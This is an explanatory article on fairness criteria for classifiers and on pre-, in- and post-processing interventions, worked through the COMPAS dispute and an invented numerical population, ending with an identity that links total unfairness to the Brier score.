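# Fairness interventions in classification: do they move unfairness around or add to it?

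## How unfairness in a classifier is measured

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan, using recorded information about them. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use classifiers that software has fitted to past cases. Statisticians have several ways of checking whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly, such as groups defined by race or sex, and the same classifier can pass one check and fail another. Researchers have built fairness interventions, which change the training data, the training itself or the finished model's decisions to bring a classifier closer to passing a chosen check. The effect on the other checks is less clear, since the unfairness might go away or reappear under a different measure. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, reported that many interventions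 mostly replace one violation with another, and that those that reduce accuracy tend to increase the total unfairness.

Whether they are right depends on what counts as a violation, and people were already quarrelling about that in public in 2016.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a set of scores that the company Northpointe sold to American courts and corrections departments. One of them rates, from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence within two years. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) accused this score of bias against black defendants in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. They obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges over the next two years.

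ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up and treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Among black defendants who did not reoffend (in these data, who had no new arrest that counted), 805 of 1,795 (45%) were labeled higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 (23%) among white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite error was more common among white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders labeled low risk, compared with 28% of black reoffenders.

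Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both races. Of the defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica quoted the company as calling the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are spread differently. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal-justice researchers who said they were not advocating for COMPAS, agreed with Northpointe's statistical argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared rearrest rates for each label and found rates of 73% for white and 75% for black defendants labeled high-risk, 53% and 56% for medium-risk, and 29% and 35% for low-risk. The gap was widest among low-risk defendants, so if anything that label understated the risk of black defendants relative to white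 ones.

Flores and colleagues also objected that the reporters had lumped medium and high scores together. But according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, counting only the high scores made the disparity larger, with black non-reoffenders three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in ProPublica's data that inflates the reoffending rates and affects the predictive values but barely changes the error rates.

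The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees the label wants to know how often people with that label reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting the wrong label. Both rates come from the same table of counts, but the first is a share of the people given the label and the second is a share of the people who do not reoffend.

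### Scores, thresholds and errors

An invented example shows how the choice of denominator produces the disagreement. A population of 200 people is split evenly between Group A and Group B. A model gives each person a risk score, which is the predicted probability of some outcome, such as reoffending, defaulting on a loan or having a disease. To keep the arithmetic short, the model uses only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2.

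In Group A, 50 people score 0.8, and 40 of them have the outcome. The other 50 score 0.2, and 10 of them have it. In Group B, 20 people score 0.8, and 16 of them have the outcome. The other 80 score 0.2, and 16 of them have it. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is therefore 50% in Group A and 32% in Group B.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold and act on everyone above it. The threshold here is 0.5, so the classifier flags everyone with a score of 0.8. Some flagged people have the outcome (true positives) and some do not (false positives). The table gives the resulting rates next to the same rates for COMPAS, calculated from ProPublica's counts.

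| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B | COMPAS, black defendants | COMPAS, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the outcome, out of everyone | 50% | 32% | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | flagged people, out of everyone | 50% | 20% | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | flagged people, out of those with the outcome | 80% | 50% | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | flagged people, out of those without the outcome | 20% | 5.9% | 45% | 23% |
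| Positive predictive value (PPV) | people with the outcome, out of those flagged | 80% | 80% | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | people with the outcome, out of those not flagged | 20% | 20% | 35% | 29% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions, out of everyone | 80% | 80% | 64% | 67% |

The invented classifier is a simplified version of COMPAS. In both groups, four in five flagged people have the outcome and four in five unflagged people do not. Northpointe offered this kind of evidence in defense of COMPAS. Yet the classifier finds 40 of the 50 people with the outcome in Group A and only 16 of the 32 in Group B, and it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people without the outcome in Group A and 4 of the 68 in Group B. ProPublica objected to differences of this kind in COMPAS.

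Accuracy measures only whether each person's score fell on the correct side of the threshold. The Brier score also measures how far the score was from the outcome. It is the mean of (S − Y)², where S is the risk score and Y is 1 for a person with the outcome and 0 for a person without it, and lower is better. In the invented population, 160 people have scores 0.2 away from their outcome and 40 have scores 0.8 away, so the Brier score is (160 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 200 = 0.16. It is also 0.16 within each group. Giving all 200 people the overall base rate of 0.41 as their score would result in a Brier score of about 0.24.

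### Four criteria

Each fairness criterion compares one of these quantities across groups. In the formulas, P(X | Z) is the share of people meeting condition Z who also meet condition X, G is a person's group, and D is 1 for people the classifier flags and 0 for everyone else.

**Calibration within groups** means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whichever group they belong to. For every score s:

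P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which both sides must also equal s, so that 80% of the people in each group with a score of 0.8 have the outcome. COMPAS ratings run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so only the looser version applies to them. The invented score meets the stricter version. People care about calibration because without it the same score means different things in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a decision-maker who knows that a 0.8 in one group is really a 0.6 has a clear incentive to treat the groups differently.

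Calibration is easily confused with predictive parity, which is equality of PPV across groups. Some writers, including Benger and Ligett (2026) in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require equal FOR. Northpointe argued from predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues argued from calibration. A score that takes more than two values can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is 0.5. If the flagged people in one group are split evenly between scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their PPV is 75%. If all the flagged people in the other group have a score of 0.6, their PPV is 60%. This cannot happen with only two scores, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and the two criteria are equivalent in the invented population.

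**Error-rate balance**, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call equalised odds, starts from the outcome instead of the score. It holds if, for y = 1 and for y = 0:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B)

With y = 1 the formula equalises true positive rates, and with y = 0 false positive rates. The rationale is that people with the same outcome should have had the same chance of being flagged. People in one group who never have the outcome have done nothing to warrant higher scores than such people in another group. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. When a model predicts badly for one group, unequal error rates burden that group, whereas requiring equal rates shifts the burden to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better information.

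Kleinberg and colleagues apply the same idea to scores before any threshold is applied. Among people who have the outcome, the average score should be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who do not. The invented population meets neither condition. People with the outcome average 0.68 in Group A and 0.50 in Group B, and people without it average 0.32 in Group A and 0.24 in Group B.

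The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the ratio of false positives to false negatives matters morally, because a difference between groups in that ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not unfair in itself. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

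**Equal opportunity** keeps only half of error-rate balance:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and D = 1 is the good decision, such as getting one. People who would repay then have the same chance of a loan whichever group they are in, while the criterion places no requirement on how those who would default are treated. Whether this protects the right people depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag in the invented population brings a place on a treatment programme, the unequal rates harm the 16 people in Group B who needed a place and did not get one. If a flag means detention before trial, the people wronged are the 10 in Group A whom the court detains needlessly, and the criterion that would protect them is equality of false positive rates. Both uses exist, and Chouldechova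 mentions a federal risk tool whose high scores can bring extra support, which a person might reasonably see as a benefit.

**Demographic parity** leaves the outcome out altogether and requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The invented classifier fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points, with rates of 50% for one group and 20% for the other. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or regulation may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. A looser variant, which its proponents tie to the "80% rule" in the legal literature, requires only that the disadvantaged group's rate be more than 80% of the other's. Current legal practice rests on demographic parity, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026),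 which recommends improving that practice. The criterion is practical because, unlike error-rate balance, it can be checked before the outcomes are known.

Hardt and colleagues make two good objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Second, a classifier that made no mistakes could fail it. In the invented population, such a classifier would fail because it would flag 50 people in Group A and 32 in Group B.

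### What an intervention could do

Elzayn and Goldin treat each violation as a matter of degree, which is reasonable because a 30-point gap in true positive rates is worse than a 3-point gap. This also makes it possible to track a violation after an intervention. The invented classifier has no calibration gap, a 30-point gap in true positive rates and a 14-point gap in false positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score can bring all such gaps to zero unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. An intervention could move the violation from one measure to another. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how Chouldechova tried this on the Broward County data, reinterpreting the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants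 and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the gap grew from 4 points to 10. An intervention could instead shrink the violation, for instance by giving the model information that separates people more sharply in both groups; Hellman expects better accuracy to lessen the unfairness she describes. It could also enlarge the violation. For example, if equalising the error rates by making some decisions at random reduces accuracy enough, the gap that opens in calibration may be larger than the one that closed.

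## How the interventions change a classifier's decisions

Fairness interventions are named for the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes the finished model's decisions. The methods described here can only change how the model uses the information it already has about people.

### Reweighing the training data

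Kamiran and Calders, the computer scientists who proposed reweighing, wanted to remove the statistical link between group and outcome from the training data without altering anyone's recorded outcome. Their method gives each person a weight, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues explain in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026). The weight is the share of people who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the share who actually have it:

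w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

In the invented population of 200, half the people are in Group A and 41% of everyone has the outcome. If group and outcome were independent, 20.5% of the population would be in Group A and have the outcome. The actual share is 25%, so each of those 50 people gets a weight of 0.205/0.25 = 0.82. People in Group A without the outcome get a weight of 1.18. In Group B, the weights are 1.28 for people with the outcome and 0.87 for people without it. Each group now has a weighted count of 41 people with the outcome and 59 without, so both weighted base rates are 41%.

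The training software then multiplies each person's contribution to the error by that person's weight. *fairmodels* (2021), a paper on the software package of that name, describes a variant called resampling for software that does not accept weights. Resampling duplicates some people's records and leaves out others until the proportions match, choosing them either at random or from those closest to the cutoff.

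Suppose the model in the example can tell the two groups apart. After reweighing, Group A's scores fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.74 and 0.15, and Group B's rise to 0.86 and 0.27. Nobody crosses the threshold of 0.5, so the decisions and the 30-point gap in true positive rates stay the same. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because 80% of the high scorers in each group still have the outcome. If the scores were more finely spread, some people in Group A would drop below the threshold and some in Group B would rise above it. Ionescu and colleagues saw this in simulations, where reweighing increased the missed cases in the group with the higher base rate.

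They also point out that people often use reweighing to reduce differences in error rates, although its weights push a model toward demographic parity. Users may not learn this from the software's documentation. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of several fairness toolkits. For AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit, they could not find which notion of fairness reweighing pursues or whether it guarantees any.

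### Changing the costs during training

Reweighing sets its weights once, by formula, and does not adjust them in response to the model's decisions. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that does make such adjustments. It uses ordinary training software that accepts two penalties for each person in the data, one for flagging them and one for not flagging them. At the start, the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The algorithm fits a classifier and measures how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates. It raises the penalty for flagging where a group's rate is too high and lowers it where the rate is too low. It then fits another classifier with the new penalties and measures again.

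In the invented population, the true positive rate is 80% in Group A and 50% in Group B, so the algorithm raises the penalty for flagging people with the outcome in Group A. The adjustments must cancel out over the 82 people with the outcome, so if the algorithm adds 0.18 for each of the 50 in Group A, it must subtract 0.28 for each of the 32 in Group B. A wrong decision about one of these people then carries a penalty 0.82 higher than a right one in Group A, and 1.28 higher in Group B. These differences equal the reweighing weights. Agarwal and colleagues note that their search can reach those weights when it targets equalised odds, although Kamiran and Calders intended them for demographic parity. The search can also go past those weights if the true positive rates still differ.

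Formally, the algorithm looks for a classifier with the smallest value of

error + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ − allowed violationₖ)

with one term for each fairness constraint k. The multiplier λₖ sets how heavily that constraint counts, and the algorithm raises it exponentially for as long as the classifiers keep violating the constraint, which is why the method is called exponentiated gradient. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks the classifier to make the total small and the other picks the multipliers to make it large. They prove that the average of all the rounds converges to a solution from which neither player would gain much by deviating. That average is a collection of classifiers. To decide about a new person, the system draws one of them at random and uses its decision.

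An organisation that does not want random decisions can use a simpler version, which tries a grid of multiplier values, fits one classifier for each and keeps the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. This works for two groups. With four groups, equalised odds would require a search in six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues think would take too much computation.

The method's guarantee for new people depends on how many people in the training data share a group and an outcome, so it is weakest for small groups. The method also cannot target calibration or predictive parity, because those criteria compare people who received the same score or decision, and that set of people changes whenever the algorithm changes the classifier. It can therefore bring error rates closer together without controlling what happens to PPV.

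### Penalties

A penalty is a simpler way to use the same idea, because someone fixes λ in advance instead of letting an algorithm adjust it. Elzayn and Goldin did this with logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. The penalised version maximises

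log-likelihood − λ × imbalance

where the imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. With λ = 0 the model pursues accuracy alone. As λ goes to infinity, as Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, put it for their own version, the fairness conditions hold without regard to accuracy. In between, λ sets an exchange rate and not a limit, so whoever builds the model has to try several values and see how much imbalance is left.

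The effect also depends on the form of the penalty. Elzayn and Goldin penalize the signed imbalance, so a large enough λ can push the imbalance past zero, to the point where it favors the other group. Kim and colleagues square the violation, which penalizes a gap in either direction.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the formula for the violation with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), this model, the adversary, predicts a person's group from the classifier's output. If the output helps it do so, training changes the classifier to remove the information about the group. The adversary's inputs determine the fairness criterion. If it gets only the classifier's output, the criterion is demographic parity. If it also gets the person's true outcome, the classifier's output helps only when it differs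 between groups among people with the same true outcome, so the criterion is equalised odds.

Each training step uses two gradients, which are lists of how much a small change to each of the classifier's weights would change an error. One is for the classifier's own error, L_P, and the other is for the adversary's error, L_A. The classifier's weights move against

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

The middle term is the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it prevents the classifier from improving in a way that would help the adversary. The last term, scaled by α, makes the adversary's predictions worse.

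Zhang and colleagues prove that the classifier satisfies the criterion if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, though they acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet the proof's assumptions. Without adjustments, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, so they had to increase α and reduce the step size as training went on.

They tested the method on the Adult dataset of US census records by predicting who earned more than $50,000. Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The true positive rate stayed at 55% for women and fell from 63% to 57% for men, while the false positive rate rose from 2% to 6% for women and fell from 9% to 7% for men, which is close to equalised odds. But the method got there by adding wrong positive predictions for women, which rose from 120 to 313, while correct ones rose only from 325 to 327. PPV, calculated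 from the same counts, fell from 73% to 51% for women and rose from 75% to 78% for men, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 26.

### Changing the decisions of a finished model

Post-processing adjusts a model's decisions without changing the model. The simplest kind gives each group its own threshold. Lowering a group's threshold flags more of its members, which raises both its true and its false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues show that two thresholds are enough for equal opportunity if scores vary continuously, because one can adjust each threshold until the true positive rates match.

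The reject-option rule changes decisions only in a band around the threshold, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Within the band, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the favorable decision and everyone else gets the unfavorable one. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raising it by the same amount for everyone else. The rule works best when many people have scores near the middle. The invented population has none, so a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would change nothing, and a band wide enough to include 0.2 and 0.8 would decide all 200 cases by group alone.

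Separate thresholds are usually not enough for equalised odds, because the true and false positive rates must both match across groups. Hardt and colleagues explain their solution with a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Each threshold produces one point for each group. Moving the threshold from flagging nobody to flagging everybody traces a curve from the bottom left corner to the top right, called the ROC curve. Switching at random between two thresholds reaches any point on the straight line between their points. A group can therefore reach any point between the diagonal, where a classifier is no better than guessing, and its ROC curve, with any dents in the curve bridged by straight lines. This area is the group's ROC hull.

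Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, at a point where their hulls overlap. The procedure picks the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss from errors, then finds thresholds and probabilities that bring each group there. The lower of the two curves limits the overlap, so the group for which the model predicts worst determines which rates both groups can have. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions, an informative predictor can always reach some useful point this way.

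If the model outputs only yes or no, four probabilities define the intervention, one for each combination of group and original decision. Each person's new decision is drawn at random, with the probability of a yes set by their combination. For some combinations that probability may be 0 or 1. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) uses the same four probabilities.

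### The procedure on the invented population

Because the invented model has only two scores, each hull is a triangle. Two of the corners are the same for both groups, (0, 0) for flagging nobody and (1, 1) for flagging everybody. The third is the original classifier, which is at (0.20, 0.80) for Group A and (0.059, 0.50) for Group B. The upper edges of the triangles cross where

4 × FPR = 15/32 + (17/32) × FPR

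so the false positive rate is 5/37, or 13.5%, and the true positive rate is 20/37, or 54.1%. The left side of the equation is Group A's edge from the origin, and the right side is Group B's edge toward (1, 1). At the crossing point 73.2% of all decisions are correct. Flagging nobody would also equalise the error rates, with 59% correct, and flagging everybody would result in 41%.

To bring Group A down to this point, the procedure flags each of its high scorers with a probability of 25/37 (68%) and never flags its low scorers. To bring Group B up, it flags all of the group's high scorers, and it flags each low scorer with a probability of 3/37 (8%). The table shows the expected results.

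| Measure | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 33.8% | 26.5% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65.3% |
| FOR | 20% | 20% | 34.7% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70.3% | 76.1% |

The error rates are now equal, but the predictive values, which used to be equal, are 15 points apart in both rows. In Group A, the high scorers who lose their flag by chance join the unflagged people, and 80% of them have the outcome, so FOR rises. PPV stays the same because 80% of the high scorers who keep their flag also have the outcome. In Group B, the newly flagged people are low scorers, only 20% of whom have the outcome, so PPV falls. Overall accuracy has fallen from 80% to 73.2%.

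Equal opportunity would reduce accuracy slightly less here. The best solution leaves Group B as it was and flags Group A's high scorers with a probability of 5/8, for an accuracy of 74.4%. It still needs randomisation because the scores take only two values, so no threshold gives the required rate. Pleiss and colleagues later designed a variant of the procedure, calibrated equalised odds, that keeps calibration but drops part of the error-rate condition.

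### Allowing a small gap

Two people in Group A with the same score of 0.8 can now receive different decisions by lottery, which many organisations would find hard to defend. Relaxing the constraint reduces the need for lotteries. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, require only that the groups' true positive rates differ by no more than r, and likewise their false positive rates. Each group's point can then be anywhere in its own hull, provided the two points are within r of each other along both axes. The expected loss from errors is a weighted sum of the rates, and the edges of the hulls and the limits on the gap are straight lines, so the problem is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

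A corner of a hull corresponds to a plain threshold, with no randomness. Strict equality forces both groups onto a single point, which will rarely be a corner for both. It may even be deep inside one group's hull, and then the coin flips affect people over a wide range of scores. With some slack, each group can move back toward the threshold that suits it best. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, a gap of 0.05 was enough to remove the randomisation. The invented population has only one useful corner in each hull, so randomisation takes longer to disappear:

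| Allowed gap r | Chance of a flag for A's high scorers | Chance of a flag for B's low scorers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | 8.1% | 73.2% |
| 0.05 | 70.9% | 3.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.10 | 75% | 0% | 76.3% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

With r = 0.10 the procedure no longer touches Group B. At 0.30 the original classifier already meets the condition.

### What each method requires

The choice of method often depends on what an organisation can change. All of these methods require data on people's groups during setup, but they differ in what they require afterwards.

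| Method | What someone must be able to change | Group needed for each new decision? | Random decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Training data, followed by a new fit | No | No |
| Reductions | Costs in training, over many fits | No | Yes, except with grid search |
| Penalty | The formula that training optimises | No | No |
| Adversarial training | The training steps of a gradient-based model | No | No |
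| Group thresholds, reject option | Decisions only | Yes | No |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | Decisions only | Yes | Usually |

Agarwal and colleagues criticize post-processing because the person's group may not be available when the decision is made. Mishler and colleagues, by contrast, stress that many risk tools belong to companies that do not let outsiders modify them. Post-processing needs only the tool's output and the person's group, so a court or an agency could add it to a tool already in use.

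Mishler and colleagues also question equalising error rates on recorded outcomes, since earlier decisions may have influenced them. They imagine a school district that gives tutors to students at risk of failing. A student who passed because of a tutor is recorded as not having needed one. In their simulation, a tool with perfectly equal error rates on the recorded outcomes misses more of the students who would have failed without help, and misses more of them in the minority group, which has the greater need. If tutoring works for more than half of the students who would otherwise fail, and the district follows the tool, a smaller share of the minority students who need a tutor get one than before the tool existed. Their method uses the same four probabilities but equalises error rates on an estimate of what would have happened without the tutor.

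## The identity that links total unfairness to prediction error

Equalising the error rates of the invented classifier closed its gaps in true and false positive rates but opened gaps in PPV and FOR. Whether the classifier became fairer overall depends on how much each gap counts. Elzayn and Goldin weight the gaps so that they can be meaningfully added. They prove that the sum, which they call the total unfairness budget, equals the model's Brier score times a constant that does not depend on the model. "Net total unfairness" is a more exact name, because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

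### Weighting the gaps

For a risk score S, an outcome Y and a group G, error-rate imbalance is the average score of people in Group A with outcome y minus the average score of people in Group B with the same outcome. Miscalibration is how often people in Group A with score s have the outcome minus how often people in Group B with the same score do.

The weight of each gap is the share of the population it concerns, multiplied by the two groups' shares of those people:

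weight(y) = P(Y = y) × P(G = A | Y = y) × P(G = B | Y = y)

The weight of a miscalibration gap has the same form, with S = s in place of Y = y. A gap therefore has the most weight when it concerns many people who are split evenly between the groups.

In the invented population, 82 of the 200 people have the outcome, 50 in Group A and 32 in Group B. The weight for people with the outcome is 82/200 × 50/82 × 32/82 = 0.098, and the weight for the 118 people without it is 0.144. The average score is higher in Group A than in Group B, by 0.18 among people with the outcome and by 0.085 among people without it. The weighted imbalance is therefore 0.18 × 0.098 + 0.085 × 0.144 = 0.0298. The score is calibrated within groups, so there is no miscalibration to add.

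The identity is

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = Brier score × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

Group A makes up 50 of the 82 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 50 of the 118 without it (42.4%), so the bracket is 0.610 − 0.424 = 0.186. The Brier score is 0.160, and 0.160 × 0.186 = 0.0298, as the identity requires.

The bracketed term depends only on the population, and it is zero when the base rates are equal. Swapping the group labels reverses every sign in the equation and changes nothing else. If every gap is zero, either the Brier score or the bracketed term must also be zero, which is the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

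### Why the identity holds

The proof uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities tend to rise and fall together. When one quantity is membership of Group A, the covariance equals the gap between the two groups' averages of the other quantity, multiplied by each group's share of the people concerned. The weights contain the same product of shares, so the weighted imbalance is the average covariance between score and group among people with the same outcome, and the weighted miscalibration is the average covariance between outcome and group among people with the same score.

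When a population is sorted into bins, the law of total covariance splits any covariance into two parts, the average covariance within the bins and the covariance of the bins' averages. Elzayn and Goldin apply the law twice, and the invented population provides numbers for each step.

They start with the covariance between outcome and group, which is 0.045 here, and sort people by score. The covariance inside the bins is the weighted miscalibration. What remains is the covariance between the average outcome at each score and Group A's share at each score. If the score is globally calibrated, meaning that people with a score of s have the outcome at a rate of s when both groups are counted together, the average outcome at each score is the score itself. The remainder is then the covariance between score and group:

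Cov(Y, G) = weighted miscalibration + Cov(S, G)

In the example, both covariances are 0.045 and the miscalibration is zero.

Next they take Cov(S, G) and sort people by outcome. The covariance inside the bins is the weighted imbalance:

Cov(S, G) = weighted imbalance + Cov(average S at each outcome, share of Group A at each outcome)

Here, 0.045 = 0.0298 + 0.0152. The two lines together mean that imbalance and miscalibration add up to Cov(Y, G) minus the last covariance.

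With a yes-or-no outcome, both covariances are simple products. Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) times the bracket. The other covariance is that product multiplied by the difference in average score between people with the outcome and people without it. For a globally calibrated score, this difference equals Var(S)/Var(Y), so the second covariance is Var(S) times the bracket. The subtraction then leaves the bracket times (Var(Y) − Var(S)), and the term in parentheses is the Brier score. In the example, the Brier score is 0.2419 − 0.0819 = 0.160.

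### The version for decisions

People usually face decisions and not scores, and a decision is only a yes or a no. Elzayn and Goldin turn decisions back into a score by giving every flagged person the classifier's overall PPV and every unflagged person its overall FOR. This derived score is globally calibrated by construction. Its miscalibration gaps are the gaps in PPV and FOR between the groups. Its imbalance gaps are the gaps in true and false positive rates, multiplied by PPV − FOR because that is the distance between the two possible scores. The identity becomes

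weight(flagged) × PPV gap + weight(unflagged) × FOR gap + (PPV − FOR) × [weight(Y = 1) × TPR gap + weight(Y = 0) × FPR gap] = Brier score of the derived score × bracket

The original invented classifier has an overall PPV of 0.8 and FOR of 0.2, so the derived score is the same as the model's own and the total is again 0.0298, all of it error-rate imbalance. After the equalised-odds correction, the classifier flags 60.3 people on average. Of those it flags, 73.5% have the outcome, compared with 27.0% of those it does not flag. The Brier score of the derived score rises to 0.196, so the total is now 0.196 × 0.186 = 0.0365. The error-rate gaps are zero, while the PPV and FOR gaps are both 14.7 points and contribute 0.0109 and 0.0256 respectively. The correction has moved all of the unfairness from error rates to calibration and increased the total by about 23%.

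The same calculation on ProPublica's counts for COMPAS gives a net total of 0.0263 for the split between low-risk and higher-risk labels. Unequal error rates, the subject of ProPublica's complaint, contribute 0.0147, slightly more than half. Unequal predictive values contribute the other 0.0116. Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing to the PPVs, but most of that 0.0116 comes from the gap in reoffending among people labeled low-risk.

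### Gaps in opposite directions

The nonzero gaps in each of these examples all have the same sign. The COMPAS figures are all higher for black defendants, and in the invented population Group A has the higher figure wherever the groups differ, both before and after the correction. But a classifier can have a positive imbalance and a negative miscalibration, and then the two partly cancel.

Suppose a different classifier flags 70 people in Group A, 45 of them correctly, and 12 people in Group B, 11 of them correctly. It catches 90% of the people with the outcome in Group A and 34% in Group B, and it incorrectly flags 50% of the people without the outcome in Group A and 1.5% in Group B. Its flags are also less reliable for Group A, with a PPV of 64% compared with 92% for Group B. Overall, 74% of its decisions are correct. By most people's standards this is the worst classifier so far, but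 its net total of 0.0354 is lower than the corrected classifier's. The net total is the sum of an imbalance of +0.0574 and a miscalibration of −0.0221. The gross total, which is the sum of their absolute values, is 0.0795.

Now suppose another classifier also flags 82 people, 56 of them correctly, but spreads its mistakes more evenly. It flags 47 people in Group A (35 correctly) and 35 in Group B (21 correctly).

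| Classifier | Correct decisions | Brier score of the derived score | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Net total | Gross total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.160 | +0.0298 | 0 | 0.0298 | 0.0298 |
| After equalised odds | 73.2% | 0.196 | 0 | +0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Lopsided errors | 74% | 0.190 | +0.0574 | −0.0221 | 0.0354 | 0.0795 |
| Same errors, spread evenly | 74% | 0.190 | +0.0042 | +0.0311 | 0.0354 | 0.0354 |

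The last two classifiers have the same net total because they have the same Brier score. In a given population, the net total is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, so it does not depend on which group bears the errors. The net total therefore grows when accuracy falls, but only because it is the prediction error rescaled. The gross total can shrink when accuracy falls. The corrected classifier is less accurate than the lopsided one and has a higher net total, but its gross total is less than half as large.

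The gross total can never be smaller than the net total, so the identity still sets a minimum for it, and a worse Brier score raises that minimum. When all of a classifier's gaps point the same way, as they do for the original invented classifier and the COMPAS labels, the gross total is already at the minimum, so any intervention that worsens the Brier score must also raise the gross total. When the gaps point in opposite directions, the gross total is above the minimum, and an intervention can reduce it while making the classifier less accurate.

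Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that the identity is signed and do not claim that offsetting gaps are morally acceptable. They suggest that a regulator who cares about the sum of absolute gaps, or the largest of them, could minimise that quantity and treat the identity as a constraint. But their summary, that accuracy and fairness are complements, can easily be read as a claim about the sum of absolute gaps, which the proof does not support.

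### What the identity requires

**The identity requires a globally calibrated score.** In the invented population, reweighing broke this calibration by lowering Group A's scores and raising Group B's. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.160 to 0.164, so the identity would predict a total of 0.0305. The actual total is almost zero because the imbalances among people with and without the outcome now have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Miscalibration gets no weight in the total because no score occurs in both groups, even though the high scores, now 0.74 in Group A and 0.86 in Group B, both correspond to an 80% chance of the outcome.

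Replacing each score with the outcome rate among people with that score restores global calibration. Elzayn and Goldin use isotonic regression for this in their experiments, which fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to outcome rates. On the invented population, it would turn 0.74 and 0.86 back into 0.8, and 0.15 and 0.27 back into 0.2, erasing the effect of reweighing. With more finely spread scores, recalibration would undo less, because it applies one curve to everyone while reweighing pushes the two groups in opposite directions. The identity then describes the recalibrated model, which may not be the one an organisation uses.

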